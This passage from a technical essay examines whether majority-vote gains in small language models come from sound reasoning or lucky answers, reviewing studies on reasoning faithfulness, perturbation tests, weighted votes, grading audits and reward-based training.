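where D₁ = KL(whole chain ‖ needed steps) and D₂ = KL(needed steps ‖ no steps). Suppose a model chooses between 12 and 24 on the penguin problem, and gives 12 a probability of 90% after the whole chain, 80% after the needed steps and 40% after none. Then D₁ is 0.037, D₂ is 0.335 and U is about 10%. The needed steps account for most of the chain's influence, and the rest comes from text that should have been irrelevant.

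Liu and colleagues found no consistent relationship between how faithful the reasoning was and whether the answer was right. For the largest model, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, the reasoning given with wrong answers was slightly more faithful than that given with right ones on two mathematics tests, and less faithful on a test that requires combining facts from several texts. Filtering out answers with less faithful reasoning would therefore not reliably remove the wrong ones.

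Less faithful answers, however, tended to be more uncertain. Across all the models and tests, the rank correlation between U and the entropy of the answer ranged from 0.33 to 0.80. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible answers. It is zero when one answer has all the probability and one bit when two answers are equally likely. Unfaithfulness measured over the whole chain showed no clear link with answer entropy. Part of the correlation with U may be almost automatic, because entropy and D₁ will both be close to zero when the last step states the answer and the model only has to copy it.

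It is tempting to conclude that narrowly won votes rest on less faithful chains. But Liu and colleagues measured the uncertainty that remains after one chain, whereas a narrow vote reflects disagreement between chains. The two are related by

entropy over all votes = average entropy after a chain + information the chain gives about the answer

A vote can be close because the chains reach different results or because the answer is still uncertain once a chain is finished. In one hypothetical model, 60% of chains reason their way to 12 and 40% to 24, and each chain's final answer is certain to match its result. In another, every chain stops before the last subtraction, and the model then answers 12 with a probability of 60% and 24 with a probability of 40%. Both models produce the same distribution of votes, with a total entropy of 0.97 bits. In the first, all the entropy comes from differences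 between the chains, so the link between uncertainty and unfaithfulness gives no reason to distrust the votes for 12. In the second, all the entropy remains after the chain is finished and a random draw decides each vote, so the votes for 12 are the kind of uncertain answers that Liu and colleagues found to be less faithful.

If small models mostly resemble the second case, the written steps did little to determine the votes behind their narrow wins. This could affect much of the voting gain, since most of the wins Yang and colleagues recorded for Qwen-2.5-0.5B were narrow. Anyone running a small model can find out which case applies from probabilities the model already computes. For each question, they would record the entropy of the answer after each chain and compare the average with the entropy of the votes.

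## Tests that perturb or filter the votes

Researchers can also test how a model reaches its votes without looking at its probabilities. They change something that doesn't affect the problem, such as the order of the options or the last lines of a reasoning chain, and check whether the model gives the same answer. A sound derivation of 12 penguins should still lead to 12, while a blind guess or two errors that happened to cancel usually should not. A program can then give more weight to the answers that stay the same, or discard the rest.

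A shortcut, however, also gives the same answer again and again, so it can pass such a test as easily as a valid method.

### Finishing a chain twice

Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, cut each sampled chain short and had the model finish it again:

1. The program keeps the first 75% of the chain's tokens and discards the rest.
2. The model continues from the cut and gives a second answer.
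3. If the two answers match, that answer gets a weight of 1. If they differ, each gets a smaller weight (1/2, 1/4 or 1/8, depending on the version).
4. The program adds up the weights over all chains and returns the answer with the highest total.

They tried this with five models on three mathematics competitions and a set of olympiad-level science questions. Right answers came back more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations. The only small model was Nemotron2-9B, with 9 billion parameters:

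| Test | Right answers that came back | Wrong answers that came back | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience-Olympiad | 45.0% | 37.5% | 45% |
| HMMT 2026 | 79.3% | 49.6% | 38% |
| AIME 2025 | 69.5% | 43.2% | 38% |
| Brumo 2025 | 81.2% | 54.7% | 40% |

The last column follows from a theorem in the paper about questions with two possible answers. Let p be the chance that a chain is right, and let r_C and r_W be the chances that a right and a wrong answer come back. When a chain's two answers differ, both get the same weight and cancel. That leaves p × r_C for the right answer and (1 − p) × r_W for the wrong one, so with enough chains the right answer wins if

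p > r_W / (r_C + r_W)

A plain vote needs p above 50%. At the HMMT rates, the weighted vote needs p above only about 38%, if those average rates hold for the question at hand.

The small model gained little in practice. With a budget of a million tokens and a weight of 1/4 for answers that did not match, its accuracy ranged from 0.2 points below a plain vote's to 0.9 points above. The 14-billion-parameter Ministral model, whose own confidence scores ranked wrong chains above right ones, gained 6 points on the AIME. Across all the models, the method typically came close to a plain vote's accuracy with 4.6 times fewer tokens, but it saved no tokens for Nemotron2-9B on science questions.

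These results are relevant to the voting gain but provide little evidence about luck, because Iwase and colleagues compared right answers with wrong ones and did not grade the steps. Chain 5 in the penguin example, which left out the subtraction, shows how an unsound chain can pass. If the cut comes after its two 12s, the model may repeat the last number again or do the subtraction properly, and both give 12.

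A solution with cancelling errors fails the test only if the cut falls between the errors. In the earlier example, the model calculated a third of 36 as 13, then made up for it with a wrong sum. If the cut removes the sum but keeps the 13, a correct addition gives 26 and a final answer of 10. If both errors come before the cut, the model will probably answer 12 again.

Right answers can also recur much more often than wrong ones when most of the right ones are lucky. Suppose the program discarded the whole chain and generated a new one to get the second answer. The shortcut model described earlier would repeat its right answers 40% of the time and its wrong answers about 10%, because most of the wrong ones are scattered. The gap would be about 30 points, although three-quarters of that model's right answers come from a shortcut.

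The rate at which right answers came back also doesn't show how many of them were sound. Nemotron2-9B's 45% on the science questions could mean that every right chain was sound but hard to repeat, or that half were sound and came back 90% of the time while the lucky half never did.

### Redrawing the question

Another approach is to change how the question looks. The usual way is to reword the text, but a paraphrase can shift the meaning slightly, which may justify a different answer. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, avoided this problem by using charts. A program drew the same data eight times in different styles, varying the colours, gridlines, plotting software and so on, so the correct answer could not change.

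They tested three small models that accept images, on 1,050 questions each. The table compares a single answer with two kinds of vote:

| Model | One drawing, one answer | Vote over eight samples, same drawing | Vote over eight drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 57.1% | 56.3% | 62.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.4% | 64.4% | 70.1% |
| InternVL2-8B | 56.3% | 57.6% | 62.4% |

Ordinary voting, over repeated samples on one drawing, hardly helped. A model that misreads a drawing tends to misread it again in the next sample, but it may read a different drawing correctly. For numerical answers, the vote over drawings took the median instead of the most frequent answer. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the models answered greedily on the eight drawings and at a temperature of 0.7 on the repeated one.

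The kind of change mattered more than the number of changes. Switching the plotting software raised disagreement between two drawings by about 10 points, more than twice as much as any other change of style. In an earlier run, an undetected software fault caused every chart to be drawn with the same package. One of the paper's main results, whether agreement predicts correctness better than the model's token probabilities do, was reversed in that run. A perturbation test therefore needs a check that the perturbation took place.

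Agreement among sampled answers is strong evidence of correctness only when wrong answers scatter. Khanbayov and Kurban measure this scatter with a number L, chosen so that the most common wrong answer makes up at most 1/L of all wrong answers. No wrong answer can then exceed 1/L of all answers, so any answer with a larger share must be right. If the wrong answers split evenly between two values, L is 2, and any answer with more than half the votes must be right. When a wrong answer won the vote, the median estimate of L was 1.33 for both Qwen models and 1.5 for InternVL2-8B. In half of those cases, a single wrong answer made up at least three-quarters of a Qwen model's wrong answers, or two-thirds of InternVL2-8B's.

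Training can make this worse. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on its own majority answers, its answers agreed with each other more often on chart types it had not been trained on, but the accuracy of its votes on those charts fell by 10 to 27 points in five runs.

The study also has some evidence about luck. The researchers separately asked the models for the chart values needed to answer each question, and on roughly four-fifths of the questions the models got at least one value wrong. The models' single answers were right on 59% of questions on average. If the four-fifths share covers all the questions, as the paper's wording suggests, the models read every value correctly on at most a fifth of them, so about two-thirds of the right answers went with a wrong reading.

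This doesn't mean that two-thirds of them were lucky, because a model can get the heights of two bars wrong and still correctly identify the taller one. The researchers also did not check whether the separate questions reveal what information the model used to answer the main one.

### Changing the options

Multiple-choice questions allow a stricter test, in which an answer counts only if the model keeps giving it as the options change. Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation*, shuffled the options, replaced wrong ones with "none of the above", or paired the right option with a single wrong one. A question with five options produced 26 versions. The table shows how many questions several models answered correctly in the original version and in every version:

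| Model | Test | Original version right | Every version right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | MedQA (medicine) | 85% | 73% |
| MedLlama3 (7B) | MedQA | 74% | 18% |
| BioMedical Llama3 (8B) | MedQA | 73% | 31% |
| BioMistral (7B) | MedQA | 38% | 11% |
| Granite 3.0 (8B) | ARC-Challenge (science) | 82% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | ARC-Challenge | 72% | 7% |

Two 8-billion-parameter models scored 10 points apart on the original science questions but 54 points apart under the stricter rule, so size alone does not determine how stable a model's answers are.

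The prompt asked for the letter first and an explanation afterwards, and the researchers scored only the letter, so this evidence concerns direct answers rather than chains of reasoning. They also did not sample repeated answers to the same version of a question, so the study does not measure a voting gain.

The rule screens out blind guessing very effectively. Ten of the 26 versions have five options, eight have three and eight have two, so a guesser would get them all right about six times in 100 trillion. But the rule also fails models that know the answer and occasionally make a mistake. A model that is right on each version 97% of the time, independently, gets all 26 right only 45% of the time.

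Cavalin and colleagues calculate that a model would need a success rate of 0.9999 to be right in ten trials out of ten, but that is the rate needed to pass almost every time. A model that is right 90% of the time still passes all ten trials on about 35% of questions, so a pass is weaker evidence of knowledge than the calculation suggests.

The ten versions that keep five options are more informative. MedLlama3 averaged 62% on them, 12 points below its score on the original version. It also answered more than half of the ten correctly on only 62% of questions, so requiring a majority across versions did not recover the loss. An ordinary vote is less strict, because the correct answer can win with less than half of the votes. The model may have memorised some published questions or favoured letters that happened to be correct more often in the original order.

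### Stable shortcuts and fragile derivations

Shuffling the options detects a model that always picks option A, but not one that picks whichever option shares the most words with the question, because moving an option doesn't change its words. Rewording the penguin problem has the same weakness, since a model that repeats the last number it computed will answer 12 in any wording. Changing the thirds to quarters would expose that model, but it would also create a different problem with a different answer.

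Valid reasoning can fail for the opposite reason. Suppose a derivation has 20 steps, the model gets each one right 97% of the time, and any slip spoils the answer. The model then reaches the correct answer 54% of the time, always through sound reasoning. It would pass a test that requires eight correct answers in a row less than 1% of the time, while a shortcut that gives the correct answer 95% of the time would pass about two-thirds of the time.

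These tests therefore measure how repeatable an answer is. Repeatability helps an answer win a vote, but it separates sound reasoning chains from lucky ones only when the lucky chains reach the right answer by chance rather than through a recurring error.

### Filtering and replacing votes

*Reasoning Aware Self-Consistency* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to judge the reasoning as well as the answer. The method scored each chain on features such as its length, number of steps, words shared with the question, and whether its answer had already appeared. It kept chains scoring at least 0.5, stopped sampling once it had five, and took a vote weighted by score.

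With the 7-billion-parameter Llama2 model, the filter kept the voting gain on mathematics with roughly a quarter of the computing. A single chain scored 18.5%, a plain vote over 40 chains scored 23.0%, and a filtered vote over about 11 chains scored 23.2%.

The discarded chains may have been sound. None of the features can show whether a calculation is valid, and one rewards repetition, which a shortcut easily produces. Wan and colleagues also trained the scoring program on whether final answers were right, so every chain that reached the right answer by luck was treated as a good example.

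A filter can raise accuracy even while removing sound votes. Suppose five chains give the wrong answer to the penguin problem, 24, and four give the right answer, 12. One of those four is sound but short, while the other three are long and rely on a shortcut. If three of the wrong chains are also short, a filter that removes short chains drops them along with the sound one. The right answer then wins 3–2 instead of losing 5–4, but all three of its votes are lucky.

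Replacing the winning answer is more drastic than filtering, since it can correct a wrong vote or spoil a correct one. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, counted both outcomes. They tested three models, each answering 150 competition problems by a vote over 16 chains. Only one of the models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, was small. Each model then made eight more attempts, either by reasoning again or by writing programs that were then run. A new answer replaced the vote only if enough of the eight attempts agreed on it.

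| Attempts that had to agree | Errors corrected by programs, per 100 votes | Errors introduced by programs, per 100 votes | Net gain from more reasoning, per 100 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 8 | 2.81 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 6 of 8 | 2.59 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 7 of 8 | 2.52 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 of 8 | 1.70 | 0 | 0 |

Programs corrected more errors than they introduced at every threshold. The figures are averages across the three models. At the strictest threshold, the programs changed the answer on only eight different questions, so the zeros do not prove that programs never introduce errors.

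More reasoning helped less, partly because the models repeated their mistakes. When the vote was wrong, at least five of the eight new chains agreed with it in 31% of cases. At least five programs agreed with it in only 11% of cases, but in another 29%, fewer than five programs produced a usable answer. The right answer was among the original 16 chains for only 43% of the wrong votes, so filtering those chains could not have corrected the other 57%.

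The small model's score rose most, from 69.6% to 83.6%, when eight chains from the larger Qwen3-30B could override its vote. But a vote over those eight chains alone scored 84.0%.

None of this shows whether the correct votes came from sound reasoning. A program can run without error and solve the wrong problem, and even a correct program cannot make an earlier chain of reasoning valid. If a vote is right by luck and the program is also right, the two agree and the vote stands.

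### How to audit a voting gain

To find out how much of a gain has sound support, someone has to grade the chains behind it. An audit could work as follows:

1. Draw N chains for each question and take the vote.
2. Pick one of the N chains at random to represent single sampling. If its answer is right, grade its steps.
3. If the voted answer is right, pick one of its supporters at random and grade that chain's steps.
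4. Report how often the answer was right, and how often it was right with a sound chain behind it, for the single chain and for the vote.

The graders should not know which chains came from the vote. If a model does the grading, people need to correct for its errors, as described earlier. The supporting chain must be random, because picking the most convincing one would make the vote look sounder than it is.

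Suppose the audit gives these results:

| | Single chain | Vote | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 50% | 62% | +12 points |
| Right with sound support | 40% | 49% | +9 points |
| Right by luck | 10% | 13% | +3 points |

Nine of the 12 points gained, or three-quarters, have sound support. The sound share of right answers barely changes, from 80% to 79%.

The nine points are a net figure, so sound support might appear on 17% of the questions and disappear on 8%. With 500 questions, the 95% interval would then run from about 5 to 13 points, and the graders would have to read 560 chains.

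Graders can read fewer chains if the vote ignores the reasoning steps. The chains behind a correct vote are then as sound, on average, as correct chains drawn one at a time, so graders can judge one random correct chain per question and use that verdict for both the single chain and the vote. For example, if three of five chains are correct and the graded one is sound, the question adds 0.6 to the sound total for single chains and 1 to the sound total for votes. This doesn't work for a filtered or weighted vote, which may favour sound or unsound chains, so graders must sample from the chains that vote used, in proportion to their weights.

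The audit does not show whether the right answer would have won without its lucky votes. For the guessing model described earlier, accuracy with sound support rises from 20% to 50% given enough votes. The audit would therefore count half of the 60-point gain as having sound support, even though the right answer would still win without the guesses.

### Removing lucky votes fairly

A recount can test whether the gain depends on luck, but it is biased against the language model if it removes lucky right votes and keeps wrong guesses, as the guessing model showed. Suppose two of 22 chains reason soundly to the right answer and the other 20 guess blindly, five for each of four options. Removing only the five lucky guesses would cut the right answer from seven votes to two, against five for each wrong one.

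Auditors usually cannot tell which wrong answers were guesses, but they can estimate how many to remove. With four options, there should be about three wrong blind guesses for each lucky one, so for every lucky guess auditors remove from the right option, they can remove one vote from each wrong option. In the example, this removes all 20 guesses, and the right answer wins two votes to none.

A shortcut that always gives the right answer on a question needs no such correction, and shuffling the options helps distinguish it from guessing. Blind guesses still spread evenly over the options after a shuffle. A model that relies on an option's wording keeps voting for that option in its new position, while a model that habitually chooses one letter keeps voting for that letter.

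## Experiments that hold model size fixed

Small and large models usually differ in training as well as size, so size may not be the reason a small model reaches more right answers by luck than a large one. Researchers can separate the two causes by keeping the number of parameters the same and changing how they train or run the model. If the same small model reasons much more soundly after different training, its size alone does not explain its lucky answers. Most of these experiments measure accuracy and the quality of the reasoning steps without taking a vote. One from September 2026 takes a vote but does not grade the reasoning chains.

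### Rewarding right answers

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers is a common way to train a model to reason. In one widely used version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes a group of chains for the same question. A program gives each chain a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, then calculates the chain's advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

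Training makes chains with a positive advantage more probable and chains with a negative one less probable. In the penguin example, three of the five chains ended in 12, so the average reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation (SD) is 0.49. Chains 1, 3 and 5 each have an advantage of +0.82, and chains 2 and 4 each have −1.22. Training therefore reinforces chain 5, which left out the subtraction, as strongly as the two sound chains.

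Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that this kind of training favours valid reasoning anyway. Let α be the probability that a sound chain ends in the right answer, β the same probability for an unsound chain, and p the share of chains that are sound. Their main assumption is that α is greater than β. The average reward is pα + (1 − p)β, and a sound chain earns α on average, which is (1 − p)(α − β) more. For a large group, the expected advantages are therefore

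sound chain: (1 − p)(α − β) / SD

unsound chain: −p(α − β) / SD

Sound chains gain on average and unsound ones lose, so Wen and colleagues conclude that p keeps rising during training.

### When a shortcut pays as well

If a shortcut is as reliable as a valid method, α equals β, both expressions are zero, and training favors neither. On a single question, the shortcut can even do better. Repeating the last number always gives 12 on the penguin problem, while a model that works through every step might get the wrong answer a fifth of the time. If half the chains use each approach, the sound ones have an average advantage of −0.33, and training makes them less likely.

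The version with quarters corrects this because the shortcut gives a wrong answer there, and the sound chains have an average advantage of +0.82. Training on one question also changes how the model answers others, so the outcome depends on how often the shortcut works across the whole training set.

The argument also has a problem when α is greater than β. It shows only that unsound chains have a negative advantage on average, and these chains include both shortcuts that reach the right answer and chains that get it wrong. In the shortcut model described earlier, 10% of chains are sound, 30% reach the right answer by a shortcut and 60% are wrong. Here α is 1 and β is one-third, so the assumption holds. Unsound chains have an average advantage of −0.14, as the argument predicts, but the shortcut chains have an advantage of +1.22, the same as the sound ones.

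Suppose training multiplies the probability of every chain that reaches the right answer by the same factor, until no chains with wrong answers are left. Sound chains then rise from 10% of all chains to 25%, and shortcuts rise from 30% to 75%. Wen and colleagues' p has gone up, but three-quarters of the right answers are still lucky, the same share as before training. They expect β to fall during training, but in this example it rises to 1 because all the remaining unsound chains reach the right answer. Every chain then earns the same reward, so the model can learn nothing more from the question.

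Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may fail, and that training could then reinforce bad habits that happen to give the right answer. *FAPO* (2025), a paper on training with flawed solutions, treats this as a limit on how good the model can get. Even a negative average advantage may not remove a bad habit. *Gradient Coupling* (2025), which studies models that act over many steps, found that repeated actions did not become less common under GRPO, even though such flawed actions are often more common in failed attempts than in successful ones.

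### Counting a success only if the chain is sound

Wen and colleagues were responding to a puzzle about pass@K (called pass@N earlier). Training on answers makes a model's single attempts more accurate, but the untrained model often catches up when both get many attempts. Some researchers concluded that training only makes the model quicker to find solutions it could already reach. Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the untrained model's extra successes were lucky. This is plausible on the AIME, where blind guessing would score 64% with 1,024 attempts, the most they used.

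They proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts a success only if the chain and its answer are both right. If a model writes G chains for a question and D of them meet that standard, then

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K) / C(G, K)

The fraction is the chance that a random selection of K chains contains none of the D good ones. Pass@K uses the same formula but replaces D with the number of chains that have the right answer. For example, if four of ten chains have the right answer and only one of those is sound, Pass@5 is 97.6% and CoT-Pass@5 is 50%.

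The step checker, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judged every chain three times. It was smaller than the models being tested, which were Qwen2.5-32B and a version of it trained on answers, DAPO-Qwen-32B. As K grew, the untrained model caught up with the trained one on pass@K and even overtook it. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every K. Where the untrained model had caught up on pass@K, the gap between the two measures must therefore have been wider before training than after it. The trained model's advantage on CoT-Pass@K was less clear on two easier sets of problems and absent on a set with many physics questions.

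In one of the untrained model's solutions, the step checker flagged two errors that together produced the correct answer. The problem concerns rhombuses whose corners lie on a hyperbola, and asks for the largest number that is less than the square of the diagonal BD for all of them. The answer is 480. The model assumed that the rhombus was a square, which it need not be. The squared diagonal of the square is 960, but the model also placed a corner at the wrong distance from the centre, which halved the result to 480.

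Wen and colleagues also repeated the training and tracked the share of correct answers whose reasoning chains passed the check. By this measure, soundness rose steadily, but more slowly than accuracy. After 180 training steps, the model answered nearly all the easier training questions correctly, while a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning.

These results are evidence about how often right answers are lucky, but they don't measure the voting gain, because CoT-Pass@K needs only one good chain and ignores which answer is most common. Needing only one good chain also makes the metric sensitive to the checker's mistakes. If a question has 20 lucky chains and the checker has an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving each one, there is an 88% chance that it approves at least one. Wen and colleagues list the use of a model as the checker as a key limitation,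 along with the focus on mathematics and the small number of trained models. They examined difficult cases by hand and found the checker fairly reliable.

A later test of Wen and colleagues' checker was much less favourable. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) changed one number in the middle of each of 720 correct solutions by Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B. The checker approved 90% of the original solutions and 92% of the altered ones. Two larger checkers did no better at noticing the change. The test was demanding because one wrong number in a long solution may look like a typing error if the later steps don't use it. But it shows that approval from these checkers is weak evidence that every step is right.

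Taşaltı and colleagues also found that the average gap between the two measures shrank from 19.7 points for Qwen2.5-generation models to 4.1 points for newer ones. The newer models may reason better, or their mistakes may be harder for the checker to detect. The 19.7-point gap does show that the checking process rejected many of the older models' solutions, so Wen and colleagues' result does not simply restate pass@K.

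Human inspection gives a more positive picture of right answers in general. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) checked a random sample of outputs by hand and found that valid reasoning supported most of the right answers. A large minority could still be lucky, such as the 32% that annotators found in one set of olympiad problems.

### Starting from bad examples

Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, ran a similar kind of training on the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2-1B, but deliberately taught it flawed reasoning before rewarding it for right answers. Their 360 corrupted training sets contained solutions to GSM8K problems with mistakes such as wrong operators and missing steps. A third of the sets paired a wrong reasoning chain with the right answer, so the model learned from lucky answers.

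The model averaged 13.8% accuracy after training on only corrupt examples and 43.6% after training on clean ones. Rewarding right answers then raised both scores to about 60%, and even the worst starting point ended within 1.83 points of the clean one. A question counted as correct if either of the model's two attempts was right. With eight nonsense examples, such as "655 + 115 = 26", the model's final score was 69.3%, compared with 35% without any examples.

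Misra and colleagues conclude that the examples teach the model a format and that the reasoning then develops through reinforcement learning. A model probably could not solve so many open-answer problems without much valid calculation. But these figures count only correct final answers, so a model that had learned to produce right answers after faulty steps would score just as well.

### Rewarding the steps as well

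Rewarding only answers can leave the reasoning steps unchecked. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, rewarded the steps too, without using a model as a judge. They first trained the model to write its reasoning in a fixed format, so that a program could extract each claim, compare it with a known value and add a reward for every correct one. The program gave more weight to the kinds of claim the model still got wrong most often.

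They tested this method, verifiable process supervision, on GSM8K with Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters. In the table, "correct arithmetic" is the share of calculations that were right, and "answer matches chain" is the share of chains whose final answer matched the conclusion of their reasoning.

| Training | Accuracy | Correct arithmetic | Answer matches chain |
|---|---|---|---|
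| Format examples only | 44.6% | 63.8% | 82.1% |
| Reward for answers only | 76.0% | 68.1% | 64.7% |
| Format examples, then reward for answers | 76.0% | 65.8% | 62.1% |
| Format examples, then reward for answers and steps | 76.3% | 90.5% | 88.9% |

Rewarding answers after the format examples raised answer accuracy by 31 points but arithmetic by only two, while agreement between chain and answer fell by 20. The paper's abstract says arithmetic got worse, but its results show a small improvement. Rewarding the steps made the chains much better but did not noticeably improve answer accuracy.

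The model trained first on format examples and then on answers was right on 76.0% of questions and consistent on 62.1%. If both percentages cover the same questions, it gave a right answer that its own chain did not reach on at least 13.9% of them, or 18% of its right answers. In Zheng and colleagues' study, annotators found flawed reasoning behind 3.5% of right answers on GSM8K. Some mismatches could come from the program, since rewarding a model only for answers does little to keep its chains in a format the program can read.

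Two models with the same number of parameters and almost the same accuracy can therefore differ widely in how well their steps support their answers. But neither measure fully tests soundness. Chain 5 in the penguin example could pass both, because it contains two correct divisions and ends with the last number it calculated.

Kim and colleagues found a larger effect in chess with two 8-billion-parameter models. Each model estimated the chance of winning after several possible moves and then chose one. Rewarding good moves raised the share of best moves from 21% to 53% for Qwen3-8B and from 22% to 54% for a Llama model. But the share of positions in which the model chose the move it had rated highest fell from 96% to 72% for Qwen3-8B and from 98% to 31% for the Llama model. At least 42% of the best moves the Llama model chose were not the ones it had rated highest. With the extra reward for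 steps, both models chose the best move just as often, and they chose their highest-rated move about 98% of the time.

A position had 27 legal moves on average, so a blind guess would find the best one about 4% of the time, too rarely to explain these moves. The models had become good at choosing moves through some process that their written analysis did not describe. Kim and colleagues did not test voting, but if the models repeat those choices, voting would strengthen the choices like any other shortcut.

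### When rewarding steps makes chains worse

A reward for steps does not always lead to better reasoning. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with rewards for answers, for steps, or for a mixture. The reward for steps was the share of the model's calculations that matched a reference solution, with a penalty for chains that were much too long. They measured accuracy on the whole test and checked the validity of the chains on 45 questions:

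| Reward | Accuracy | Valid chains |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 33.1% | 25 of 45 |
| Answers only | 53.8% | 18 of 45 |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 10 of 45 |
| 90% steps, 10% answers | 61.1% | 27 of 45 |

Rewarding only the steps gave the highest accuracy but the fewest valid chains. This contradicts the abstract's claim that rewarding steps led to more valid steps than rewarding answers. The share of steps that matched the reference was also lower, at 64% compared with 77%. Adding a small reward for answers kept most of the gain in accuracy and left validity at about its starting level.

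The reward may have caused this, because it checks only individual calculations, so a chain can get them right and still contradict itself between them. The model trained on steps alone also wrote the longest chains, and Palandye and colleagues say it sometimes repeated steps or digressed before returning to the correct calculation. Accuracy could still improve because the last calculation in a GSM8K solution is usually the answer, so the step reward usually covered the answer too.

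These results come from one training run for each reward. With 45 questions, sampling alone can't explain the difference between 10 and 27 valid chains, but it could explain the difference between 18 and 25. Subtracting the validity figures from the accuracy figures would not give the number of lucky answers, because the 45 questions include a much larger share of hard problems than the full test. Palandye and colleagues also report CoT-Pass@1, but they calculate it from final answers alone, so it is ordinary accuracy and not Wen and colleagues' measure.

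### Switching reasoning on and off

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* is the study that connects a change at fixed size to voting. It compares Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with themselves, turning their long reasoning mode on or off without changing any parameters. The models answered each question eight times. They still wrote out solutions with the mode off, so the study compares more reasoning with less. On one mathematics test, the 8B model averaged 1,200 tokens with the mode off and 5,251 with it on.

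For Qwen3-8B, the middle columns of the table show how often two wrong answers to the same question matched, and the last two columns show the share of questions on which fewer than half the chains were right.

| Test | Wrong answers match, mode off | Mode on | Mostly wrong, mode off | Mode on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 38% | 51% | 11% | 3% |
| AIME | 14% | 26% | 80% | 17% |
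| AMC (competition mathematics) | 22% | 25% | 31% | 6% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science, four options) | 65% | 77% | 47% | 34% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge, ten options) | 60% | 75% | 21% | 15% |

Wrong answers matched each other more often with reasoning on in all ten comparisons, five for each model. Part of this difference could have come from the choice of questions, because a model that makes fewer mistakes makes them on different questions. The study therefore repeated the comparison on questions where each mode had produced at least two wrong answers. The pattern remained in all nine comparisons that had enough questions.

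Averaged over the questions in all five tests, voting over eight chains added 2.8 points with reasoning on and 4.6 points with it off. The gain seems to be larger with reasoning off mostly because there were more errors to correct. On MATH-500, voting raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 94.8% to 96.4% with reasoning on and from 84.4% to 89.4% with it off, removing just under a third of the errors in each case.

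The effect of more concentrated errors is harder to measure. When only a minority of chains were right, Qwen3-8B's vote still found the right answer 6.7% of the time with reasoning on and 13.0% with it off. We would expect this if wrong answers scatter less with reasoning on, but few questions were close enough to test it, and the difference could be due to chance. On the hardest tests, voting helped more with reasoning. Across the study's eight model settings, voting on the AIME added 9.2 points for those with reasoning and 4.7 for those without.

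The study also tested whether the vote improved when chains in which the model seemed more confident got more weight. It compared seven weighting methods with a plain vote in eight model settings on five tests, for 280 comparisons. No weighted vote was significantly better after correction for the number of comparisons. Before the correction, only five comparisons had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 14 or so expected by chance. The weighted and plain votes agreed 98.5% of the time, so with eight chains there was little room for weighting to help. Confidence was also an inconsistent guide to correctness. When the study combined several signals to predict whether Qwen3-8B was right, high confidence in the final answer raised the predicted chance of a correct answer with reasoning off and lowered it with reasoning on.

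### Why the smaller gain is not a measure of luck

If 90% of chains give the right answer to a question, enough votes will add 10 points whether those chains are all sound or all rely on a shortcut. A model with fewer errors gains less from voting in either case, so the 2.8 and 4.6 points are not enough to conclude that reasoning made the votes less lucky.

The study includes a formula that corrects multiple-choice scores for guessing, assuming that a model either knows the answer or picks an option at random. With four options and accuracy a, the share of questions it knows is (a − 0.25) / 0.75. Qwen3-8B scored 50.8% on GPQA-Diamond with reasoning off and 62.9% with it on. By this formula, lucky guesses made up 32% of its right answers with reasoning off and 20% with it on.

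However, two wrong answers from the model matched 65% and 77% of the time. If it guessed afresh each time, they would match only a third of the time, because there are three wrong options. Many of its wrong answers must therefore come from errors it repeats, and some of its lucky right answers may be just as repeatable. Voting would cancel out fresh guesses but not these repeated answers.

The same setup could settle the question if people graded the chains, using the audit described in the previous section on Qwen3-8B with reasoning on and off. Both conditions have the same number of parameters, so model size could not explain any change in the share of the gain with sound support.

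## Comparisons across model sizes

Retraining can change how well a small model's reasoning steps support its answers without changing its size. Size may also matter, because larger models usually solve more problems through sound reasoning. If so, the share of correct answers reached by luck should fall as models grow or improve.

Arithmetic alone gives a reason to expect this. If a model reaches the right answer by sound steps with probability s and by luck with probability ℓ, then

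lucky share of right answers = ℓ / (s + ℓ)

If the share of all answers that are right by luck (ℓ) stays at 4%, luck accounts for 29% of right answers in a model that reaches 10% of its answers through sound, correct reasoning (s), and 6% in a model where s is 60%. On multiple-choice questions, ℓ shrinks as models improve, because a model that can solve more questions guesses less often. If a model either solves a question correctly or picks one of four options at random, lucky guesses make up half of its right answers at 40% accuracy, 14% at 70% and 4% at 90%.

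The same formula applies to a system that keeps writing programs until one passes a set of tests. Here s is the chance that a program is correct, and ℓ is the chance that it is wrong but passes anyway. According to Yu Wang and colleagues, a 2024 study of this problem by Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan found that true accuracy fell as the system used more computing, because more of the accepted programs were wrong.

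However, ℓ could also grow with model size. A larger model may have memorized more published answers, which it can output even after invalid steps.

### The evidence side by side

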